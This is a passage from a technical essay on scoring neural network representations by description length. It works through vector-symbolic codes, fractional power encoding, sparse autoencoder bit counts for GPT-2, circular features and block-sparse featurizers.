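The choice hardly matters when there is noise. Without noise, the programs in the first and last rows could describe exactly the same table, one by listing the numbers and the other by generating them. The definition uses the shorter program, so the true score would be 267.

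No practical estimator would find that program. The output of a good generator looks random to any feasible test, so a network trained by prequential coding would have to learn the vectors from the data, and the code length would include roughly their full description length. The estimate would be too low by a factor of more than 50, and better training would not correct this.

The concatenated table scores 154 without noise when its 40 numbers are listed, but it would score 267 too if they came from a seed. Comparing a seeded holographic code with a listed concatenated one therefore reflects how the numbers are specified more than how the codes differ. Nobody knows of a short generator for a trained network's word vectors, so the only realistic options are to count the length of listing them or to estimate what it takes to learn them.

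### Capacity in bits per dimension

Researchers measure how much a decoder recovers by converting its accuracy into bits. If it identifies a fraction a of the words correctly from a vocabulary of V, and its mistakes fall evenly on the other words, each word yields

a log2(Va) + (1 − a) log2[V(1 − a)/(V − 1)] bits.

The information recovered per word is zero at chance accuracy and log2 V when every word is right, where V is the vocabulary size. Two-thirds accuracy with a ten-word vocabulary yields about 1.4 bits per word. The example's decoder therefore recovers about 22 of the 53 bits in each sentence, or 0.34 bits per dimension.

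Frady and colleagues (2018) put the maximum for this simple decoder at nearly 0.4 bits per dimension with 27 symbols and a little over 0.5 with very large vocabularies, whereas Plate's earlier analysis guaranteed only 0.16. However, the decoder makes many mistakes when it reaches its maximum. An approximation that assumes nearly perfect recall gives 0.27 for 27 symbols. A single ±1 vector with nothing added to it can carry 1 bit per dimension, so most of the loss is due to crosstalk.

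Better decoders remove much of it. Kleyko and colleagues compared ten of them on random sequences in 500 dimensions. One approach decodes the whole sequence, subtracts every item except one from the sum, and decodes that item again with less interference. This makes decoding worse when many of the first guesses are wrong, because each wrong subtraction adds noise. Another version subtracts one item at a time, starting with the most certain. Combining this version with methods that solve for all the items at once gave the best results.

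| Vocabulary | Earlier best (bits per dimension) | Kleyko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| 15 | 0.85 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 1.26 |

These appear to be the highest rates reported. They can exceed 1 bit per dimension because each entry in a sum of ±1 vectors is a whole number that can take many values. The best decoders need several orders of magnitude more computation than simple clean-up. The running example stores 0.83 bits per dimension, well within these rates, although vectors as short as 64 entries do worse than vectors of 500. Whether the example's parts count as readable may therefore depend entirely on the decoder.

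Clarkson and colleagues instead prove how many dimensions are enough for a given reliability. To test whether a symbol is in a rounded sum of M symbols, the dimension has to grow roughly as M log(V/p), where p is the allowed chance of failure. Their results don't translate directly into bits per dimension. They also show that rounding after every addition loses more information than rounding once at the end. If nine ±1 vectors are summed and rounded once, each agrees with the result in about 64% of its entries. If a program adds them one at a time and rounds after each step, the first vector agrees in only 50.2%, barely better than chance.

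The precision of the entries also limits capacity. Kleyko and colleagues clipped the entries of the sum to a fixed range and found that most decoders came close to their full rate once the range was wide enough, so widening it further wasted storage. Clipping did the most harm to decoders that subtract all the other items at once, since they rely on an exact sum. In the 2018 theory, a network that stores an endless stream and gradually forgets uses storage best at about 4 to 6 bits per entry, and even then only about 0.08 bits are recovered for each bit stored.

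In the running example, each activation takes about 10.7 bits at δ = 0.01. Much of that precision would be useless to a simple decoder, but C(Z) requires the program to reproduce all of it. Measuring bits per dimension can also make a code with detailed entries look better than it is, and *A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2020) warns that memory per dimension differs greatly between architectures.

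### A real number as an exponent

So far every part has been a symbol. Fractional power encoding, which Plate also introduced, handles a part that varies continuously. It starts from a base vector whose entries are complex numbers of magnitude 1, each with its own random angle φⱼ, and raises every entry to a power that depends on the encoded number. For the lamp's position p,

zⱼ(p) = e^(iφⱼβp).

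As the lamp moves, each entry turns round a circle at its own speed. *Integer Factorization with Compositional Distributed Representations* (2022) includes a constant β in its version, which scales all these speeds. Each entry is a complex number and takes two activations, so a row of 64 activations has room for 32 entries. The method doesn't work within ±1 codes, because a fractional power of −1 is a complex number.

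Binding now adds positions, because multiplying z(p) by z(q) gives z(p + q). Multiplying by one fixed vector therefore moves the lamp ten centimetres along the rail from any starting position. The encoding uses no list of positions, and nearby positions have similar vectors.

If the angles are spread evenly between −π and π, the average similarity of two vectors for positions a distance d apart approaches

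sin(πβd)/(πβd)

as the number of entries grows. This curve is the similarity kernel. *Computing with Residue Numbers in High-Dimensional Representation* (2023) derives it as the Fourier transform of the flat distribution of angles. The same paper shows that if the angles are limited to multiples of 2π/m, the kernel repeats with period m, and the code can't tell p from p + m (with β = 1). Other distributions of angles give other shapes, including a bell curve.

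With β = 8, the similarity first falls to zero at 12.5 centimetres. That is the width of one of the eight stretches in the earlier vocabulary for the rail, so it is tempting to charge 3 bits for the position. But the kernel's width is not the limit of resolution. A much smaller movement still turns all 32 entries slightly, and a decoder can add up the evidence. If w is the distance to the first zero, n the number of complex entries and σ the noise in each activation, the standard error of the best estimate is about

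0.55 wσ/√n.

For w = 12.5 centimetres, σ = 0.01 and n = 32, this is 0.12 millimetres. The position then takes about 11 bits, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence used for continuous parts, with a uniform prior over positions on the rail. Halving the noise or doubling β adds one more bit.

Frady and colleagues reach this precision in two steps. Their decoder first compares the vector with a few stored reference points, spaced closely enough that the nearest one always lies on the slope of the correct peak. It then adjusts the estimate to maximize the similarity.

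A decoder does much worse when the position is summed with 15 words that it treats as noise. The typical error rises to about 3.3 centimetres, so the position is worth only 2.9 bits, and the decoder sometimes finds the wrong peak. C(Z) assumes a program that already has the words and can subtract them exactly, so for that program the position is still an 11-bit part. Generating and reading therefore give different bit counts for continuous parts too.

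Under the published definition, the shortest program would again write the position in binary digits. Eight words would leave errors about 36 times the size of the noise, and correcting them would take about 330 extra bits per row. Adding eight more digits to the sentence would save nearly all of those bits.

Binding also combines two continuous parts. With a second set of angles ψⱼ for brightness b, and β left out for simplicity, each entry becomes

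zⱼ(p, b) = e^(i(φⱼp + ψⱼb)).

No activation encodes position alone, and the vector isn't a sum of two contributions, so an additive decoder would fail. But the parts still recombine. Multiplying two known rows entry by entry and dividing by a third gives a fourth. Requiring f to be additive would therefore reject this representation even though its parts are regular and reusable.

However, multiplication doesn't determine which parts to use. The sum and difference of position and brightness fit the same formula with different angles, (φⱼ + ψⱼ)/2 and (φⱼ − ψⱼ)/2, and a description of the table in those terms is just as short.

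### Reading language models with these codes

In *Hyperdimensional Probe*, Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025) used ±1 codes to examine six language models with 355 million to 109 billion parameters. They gave the models analogies such as "Denmark:krone=Mexico:" and trained a separate network, the encoder, to convert a model's activations into a 4,096-dimensional vector. They built the target vector by binding "Denmark" to "krone" and "Mexico" to "peso", summing the bound pairs and rounding. Unbinding the encoder's output with "Mexico" should give a vector close to the one for "peso".

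They tested the encoder on the same analogies in a different wording ("Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to"). The missing word was the best match 83% of the time on average. For Llama 4 Scout, the probe did well even though the model's most likely next word was correct in only 8% of cases, often because the model predicted a space first. In the two models for which the paper breaks down the results by subject, the probe found no concept in about 90% of arithmetic analogies.

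The results are evidence that the activations contain enough information to work out the pairs, but much weaker evidence that the models bind words in this way. The target vectors are built by multiplication, and an encoder with 55 to 71 million parameters could learn to produce them from activations that store the words quite differently. The test analogies also used word pairs from the training data, so the encoder may have learned during training that "peso" goes with "Mexico" instead of getting this from the activations. Bronzini and colleagues tried to limit this by including words with several partners, such as Australia with both Canberra and English, but the example pair in each prompt still indicates which partner to choose.

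The encoder also maps activations to parts, whereas a compression score needs f to map parts to activations. The encoder can discard most of the information that f would have to reproduce. The codebook's description length depends heavily on how it is specified. Listing its 2,996 concept vectors would take 12.3 million bits, but the software generates them from seeds, which gives a much shorter description.

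## Additive superposition of features

Vector-symbolic codes bind parts together and then add up the results. Many researchers who study trained networks use a simpler model that keeps only the addition. Each feature, such as "this text is in French", has its own direction in the space of activations, and an activation vector x is a weighted sum of these directions:

x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_D d_D.

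Here D is the number of features in the codebook, or dictionary. Each dᵢ is a fixed vector, and aᵢ is the strength of feature i, which is zero for nearly all features on any one input. Each feature is either active or not, so the list of active features is discrete, like a sentence, but their strengths are continuous. A feature can also be a filler–role pair, as in the sparse autoencoders that Zhang and McCoy built from tensor products.

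A layer with 768 activations has room for only 768 perpendicular directions, but it can represent many more features through superposition if few of them are active at once. For example, two activations can hold three features with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the second feature is active, at strength 2, the activations are (−1, 1.73). Their dot products with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1, and setting the negative values to zero gives the correct strengths. If the first two features are both active at strength 2, the dot products are 1, 1 and −2, so the strengths recovered for those two features are half their true values.

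Nobody knows a trained network's feature directions in advance, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder multiplies the activations by a matrix and sets negative results to zero, or keeps only the largest few. Its decoder uses the resulting strengths to add up the dictionary vectors. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, write the training objective as

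‖x − x̂‖² + λS(a),

where x̂ is the reconstruction and S(a) is a penalty, such as the number of active features or the sum of their strengths. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction.

### Counting the bits in a sparse description

Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the autoencoder as a code. For each active feature, the message gives its name, which takes log2 D bits, and its strength, which takes B bits. With L₀ active features, the description length is at most about

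L₀(B + log2 D).

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for judging explanations of neural networks, measures conciseness by the number of bits needed to describe the active features.

The GPT-2 autoencoder has a dictionary of 25,000 features, of which about 65 are active on each token. Identifying an active feature takes 14.6 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow 7 bits for its strength, an 8-bit number without the sign bit, because strengths are never negative. The total is 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for writing out 768 activations at 7 bits each. The comparison depends heavily on B, the number of bits per value.

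| Bits per number (B) | Sparse features (bits per token) | Dense activations (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,015 | 768 |
| 4 | 1,210 | 3,072 |
| 7 | 1,405 | 5,376 |
| 16 | 1,990 | 12,288 |

The names take 950 bits at any precision, and the dense code has no such fixed part, so the dense code is shorter below about 1.35 bits per number. The bound is also looser than necessary, because the message can list the 65 features in any order. Using a fixed order saves 302 bits, which lowers the total at 7 bits per number to 1,103 bits and the break-even point to 0.92 bits per number.

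Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider the opposite extreme, a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible activation vector, so that only one feature is ever active. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the autoencoder was trained on sequences of 128 tokens, so there are 50,257¹²⁸ possible sequences. Naming one takes 1,999 bits, so the formula gives 1,999 + 7 = 2,006 bits. The published figure is 13,993. When a reader of the forum version asked about it, they explained that they had multiplied 1,999 by 7, although their formula adds the two numbers. They pointed out that the sparse autoencoder's description, at 1,405 bits, is still shorter than even 1,999 bits.

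That conclusion relies on the dictionary having an entry for every sequence that could occur. A dataset of 300 million tokens needs at most 300 million entries, and naming one of them takes only 28 bits. This would be far fewer bits than the sparse autoencoder needs if the dictionary's own bits weren't counted, but the dictionary would be a copy of the whole dataset and take 5,376 bits per token, regardless of the number of tokens.

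The bound leaves out the dictionary because the number of bits per token needed to store it becomes negligible in a large dataset. This is reasonable for the sparse autoencoder, whose dictionary has a fixed size. The dictionary's 19.2 million numbers take about 134 million bits at 7 bits each, or 0.45 bits per token over 300 million tokens. A fair comparison still has to include the dictionary, because leaving it out isn't reasonable when it grows with the data.

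### Choosing the precision of the strengths

Ayonrinde and colleagues assumed 7 bits for GPT-2, but they measured the precision in a smaller experiment on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained autoencoders with different dictionary sizes and numbers of active features to reach a permitted mean squared error of 0.0150. They then looked for the coarsest rounding of the features' strengths that hardly affected the error. Rounding to roughly 5 bits per nonzero strength changed the error by about 0.0001, about as much as it varied between the autoencoders. They calculated the description length by adding up the entropies of the features' rounded strengths, which assigns fewer bits to rarely active features than the bound does.

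An intermediate dictionary size gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Smaller dictionaries with more active features produced small fragments, and larger ones with fewer active features produced something close to whole digits. This is encouraging for compression measures, because strokes are parts that can be recombined. However, the evidence comes from only one simple dataset and from how a random sample of features looked.

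All features had the same precision. A reader of the forum version suggested varying the precision by feature, since a network might use some features only as on or off. Ayonrinde and colleagues replied that entropy already allows for this, because an on-or-off feature takes at most one bit. That is true if the feature's strength has only two values. If the strength varies but the network uses only the feature's presence, the entropy still includes digits that do not affect the network.

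The same reader asked whether one autoencoder might be better at a coarse tolerance and another at a fine one. Ayonrinde and colleagues expected this to happen when every feature has the same precision, but had not tested it rigorously. If they are right, the choice of tolerance can reverse the ranking of two autoencoders, just as the choice of rounding step can reverse a ranking by C(Z).

Minimising bits also differs from minimising the number of active features. Suppose two on-or-off features are each active on 10% of inputs, and a dictionary can include a third feature that stands for both together. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that the third feature always reduces the average number of active features but doesn't always shorten the description. If the two features are independent, adding the third reduces the average from 0.20 to 0.19 but lengthens the description from 0.938 to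 0.954 bits per input. If they occur together on 8% of inputs, the third feature shortens the description to 0.685 bits.

The difference arises because the code describes each feature separately. A joint code would take the same number of bits for both dictionaries, since either list of active features determines the other. Ayonrinde and colleagues require separate descriptions so that people can understand each feature without considering the rest, a property they call independent additivity. Their description length therefore measures both how much information the features carry and how well the dictionary separates them.

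### Lossy and lossless scores for the same autoencoder

The GPT-2 autoencoder explains 93% of the variance in the activations. A lossy score can ignore the other 7%, but C(Z) requires the program to reproduce it to the last digit kept.

Suppose the variance is spread evenly over the 768 activations and each has a standard deviation of 100 rounding steps. Writing them out directly takes 8.69 bits each, or 6,675 bits per token. If the program already has the autoencoder's reconstruction, it only has to correct errors with 7% of the original variance, which takes 5,202 bits. The saving of about 1,473 bits is also the rate-distortion minimum for a dense code with a 7% error. But the features themselves take 1,405 bits, so the exact description is only 68 bits (about 1%) shorter than writing out the activations directly.

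The lossy comparison gives the same saving of 68 bits per token. With either lossy or lossless scoring, it takes about two million tokens for the total saving to exceed the dictionary's 134 million bits. With less data, the shortest program doesn't use the features.

The scores are very different. In the calculations below, the features and their rounded strengths count as parts, and a program that writes the activations directly counts as having no parts.

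| Tokens | Score with 7% error permitted | Score for exact reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 1 |
| 10 million | 106 | 1.27 |
| 100 million | 1,046 | 1.27 |

The lossy score is high, and keeps growing with the number of tokens, because only the dictionary is left in the denominator. The lossless score is low because every token adds 5,202 bits of corrections to the denominator. We can't tell from either score whether the missing 7% matters. If it is noise, or detail that later layers don't use, the lossless score is unfairly low. If it contains features that the autoencoder failed to find, the lossy score is misleadingly high. The autoencoder could miss features if activations contain an extraordinary number of very rare ones, a possibility that Michaud and colleagues mention.

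The saving of 68 bits is also too small to rely on. If 77 of the 768 dimensions hold 90% of the variance and the autoencoder's errors are spread evenly over all 768, a dense code can exploit the uneven variance too. The reconstruction then saves only about 500 bits, and using the features makes the exact description about 900 bits longer. If the variance is instead even and the active features are listed in a fixed order, the saving rises to 371 bits. The published figures therefore don't settle whether the features shorten an exact description of GPT-2's activations.

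### A circular feature

The basic model assumes that each feature lies along a straight line and varies only in strength, but some features have a more complicated shape. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that the language model Llama-3.1-8B's activations for the days of the week formed a loop, while those for temperatures, ages and colours formed other curves and surfaces. When they moved the activations smoothly from the centre of one group to the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly.

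Suppose a feature lies on a circle, always has strength 1 and is equally likely to be at any angle. A sparse autoencoder can cut the circle into m equal arcs and give each its own direction. If it replaces every point with the best single point for its arc, the share of the variance it loses is

1 − [sin(π/m)/(π/m)]².

A program could instead encode the angle or two coordinates in the plane of the circle. The table compares the bits needed at the same error. The two-coordinate figures use the rate-distortion formula for normally distributed numbers.

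| Arcs | Variance lost | Arc or rounded angle (bits) | Two coordinates (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19% | 2 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 5.0% | 3 | 4.3 |
| 32 | 0.32% | 5 | 8.3 |
| 128 | 0.020% | 7 | 12.3 |

Naming an arc takes exactly as many bits as stating the angle to the same precision. Coordinates take more bits because they can also describe points off the circle, which never occur here. If the feature's strength also varied, describing it would take two numbers, and coordinates would be a sensible choice.

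Arcs need a larger dictionary than the angle does. In a layer with 768 activations, 32 arcs need 32 vectors, or 24,576 numbers. The angle needs only the two vectors that define the plane, or 1,536 numbers, and a short formula with a sine and a cosine. Suppose each number takes 8 bits, the formula takes 100 bits, and the feature is active in 10,000 rows. If an error of 0.32% is permitted, there is no remainder.

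| Description | Parts (bits) | Dictionary and formula (bits) | Total (bits) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 arcs | 50,000 | 196,600 | 246,600 | 1.25 |
| Angle | 50,000 | 12,400 | 62,400 | 5.0 |
| Two coordinates | 82,800 | 12,300 | 95,100 | 7.7 |

The two coordinates have the highest ratio only because they use more bits than necessary for the parts. The minimisation excludes them and selects the angle, which gives a score of 5.0.

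The arcs take more bits than the program with the angle because a sparse autoencoder's decoder can only add up stored vectors, so it has to store each arc separately. The finite vocabulary isn't the cause. With the same error permitted, a program could use 32 words, one for each rounded angle, and a semantics that calculates the vector from the word. It would take as many bits as the program with the angle.

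Michaud and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders trained on a circle divided it into arcs. In their examples, which use 4, 8 and 24 directions, adding directions slightly reduced the training loss. The objective has no term for the size of the dictionary, so it rewards each added direction as long as the loss keeps falling. In a simulation where the most common feature could take up directions in this way, an autoencoder with 100 million directions discovered only 3 million features.

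When the strength also varied, the loss instead stopped improving at about two directions per dimension, probably one for each end of each axis, which amounts to using coordinates. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic and leave open whether autoencoders waste many directions on curved features in practice.

Bhalla and colleagues found an intermediate case in Llama. They trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. These spread each curved feature over more directions than its shape required, with some overlap between the directions. To represent calendar years, most of the autoencoders learned some features for the last digit, each active once every ten years, and others for the decade. Ten features of each kind can distinguish 100 years, so the autoencoders had learned something close to a digit code for a continuous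 quantity. The digit code may come from the text, however, since people write years in digits.

### Blocks of directions

One remedy is to let each feature have several dimensions. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) do this with block-sparse featurizers, which group the dictionary's directions into G blocks of b directions each. Only k blocks are active at a time, but all b coordinates within an active block can vary freely. A sparse autoencoder is the special case with b = 1.

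When directions are grouped into G blocks of b directions each and k blocks are active, only the active blocks have to be identified, which takes log2 (G choose k) bits. An ordinary sparse autoencoder with the same number of directions, and the same number of them active, needs log2 (Gb choose kb) bits to identify the active directions. With 8,192 blocks of three directions and 16 blocks active, identifying the blocks takes 164 bits, compared with 497 bits for identifying 48 directions out of 24,576.

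The full description length adds terms for the coordinates, the residual that the blocks leave unexplained, and a share of the dictionary. Fel and colleagues count each coordinate at the rate-distortion minimum for a normal distribution, which is ½ log2(σ²/τ²) bits for a variance σ² and a permitted squared error τ². They don't round the coordinates, so they don't have to choose a rounding step.

Their calculations use a smoother formula, ½ log2(1 + σ²/τ²), which gives almost the same result when σ² is much larger than τ² but differs for small errors. If the residual has half the permitted variance in each of 768 dimensions, the exact formula gives 0 bits and the smooth one gives 225 bits. The smooth formula therefore gives a lower bit count to a featurizer that reduces its errors further than the tolerance requires.

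To choose the tolerance, they rounded the activations of the vision model DINOv3 more and more coarsely and passed them to simple classifiers trained on the originals. Image classification and segmentation hardly suffered until the rounding had removed about 20% of the variance. Depth estimation was more sensitive, and kept 95% of its accuracy only if the rounding removed no more than about 10%. The 20% tolerance used in the main comparison therefore suits classification and segmentation better than depth estimation.

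Fel and colleagues trained 288 featurizers of three kinds on DINOv3's final layer. One kind, whose directions are perpendicular within each block, did best with block sizes between two and four. Larger blocks reduce the residual but have more coordinates to describe. At the 20% tolerance, this kind gave shorter descriptions than the sparse autoencoder for every number of blocks and active blocks they tried.

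The comparison holds G and k fixed while b changes, so naming the active blocks always takes the same number of bits. The measured advantage must therefore come from smaller residuals. Because G is fixed, a featurizer with b = 3 also has three times as many directions as the sparse autoencoder it is compared with. The dictionary term accounts for these directions by adding ½ log2 N bits per free parameter, where N is the number of tokens, much like the usual rule for fitted parameters.

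Of the two kinds without the perpendicularity constraint, one had its best block size between one and three, so the advantage of blocks was less clear. The other, which shrinks weak blocks to zero instead of keeping a fixed number, tolerated the largest blocks but needed more bits for the residual. Fel and colleagues caution that the minima are shallow and that only the general direction of the effect is reliable. A separate measurement supports blocks of a few dimensions, because even blocks that could use 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

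They also tested whether the blocks could recover known features, using artificial data with 128 features in 128 activations. Half the features were straight segments and half were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and spirals. Each row was the sum of four features, without noise. For each feature, they measured how much of the variance in its contribution a single block could reproduce. The three kinds of block-sparse featurizer reached an R² of 0.93 to 0.97. A sparse autoencoder reached about 0.53, even though it could use as many directions as each feature had dimensions. The data matched the featurizers' assumptions exactly, so the test shows that the method can work when those assumptions hold, but not whether they hold in real networks.

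Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, ran a similar test and found a lower R² than Fel and colleagues, 0.77. Fel and colleagues had reported the best settings from a sweep, which may explain part of the difference. A sparse autoencoder with the same number of parameters had an R² of 0.36. Grouping its directions after training raised this to between 0.60 and 0.65 when the features occurred independently. When some features tended to occur together, the grouped version reached 0.41 to 0.59, while the block-sparse featurizer stayed at 0.77.

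Jerpelea and Ananthram also found that some curved features still split between two blocks. A rule that stops overlapping blocks from being active together raised the share of curved features recovered well from 77% to 90%. The fixed block size also caused the opposite problem, with up to three straight features merging into one block. Mixing block sizes should have helped, but training did not match features to blocks of the right size, even when the selection rule penalized blocks for each dimension. A long description can therefore result from poor training as well as from a representation without good parts.

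Even a well-trained block may give a curve a longer description than necessary. In the image classifier InceptionV1, many neurons respond to curves, each to a narrow range of orientations. Fel and colleagues found a single 16-dimensional block that covered all orientations. As a curve rotates through 360 degrees, the block's contribution traces a closed path more complex than a circle. About 59% of its variance is in a component that completes one cycle per rotation, 18% in one that completes two, and 12% in one that completes three.

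These three components have six coordinates. If each coordinate may have a squared error of 0.2% of the block's variance, the rate-distortion formula gives 17.6 bits for all six. If the strength is fixed, stating the orientation to within a 14-degree range takes only 4.7 bits and gives about the same total error. To use this shorter description, the program would need a nonlinear function from orientation to coordinates within the block, but it could still add the blocks.
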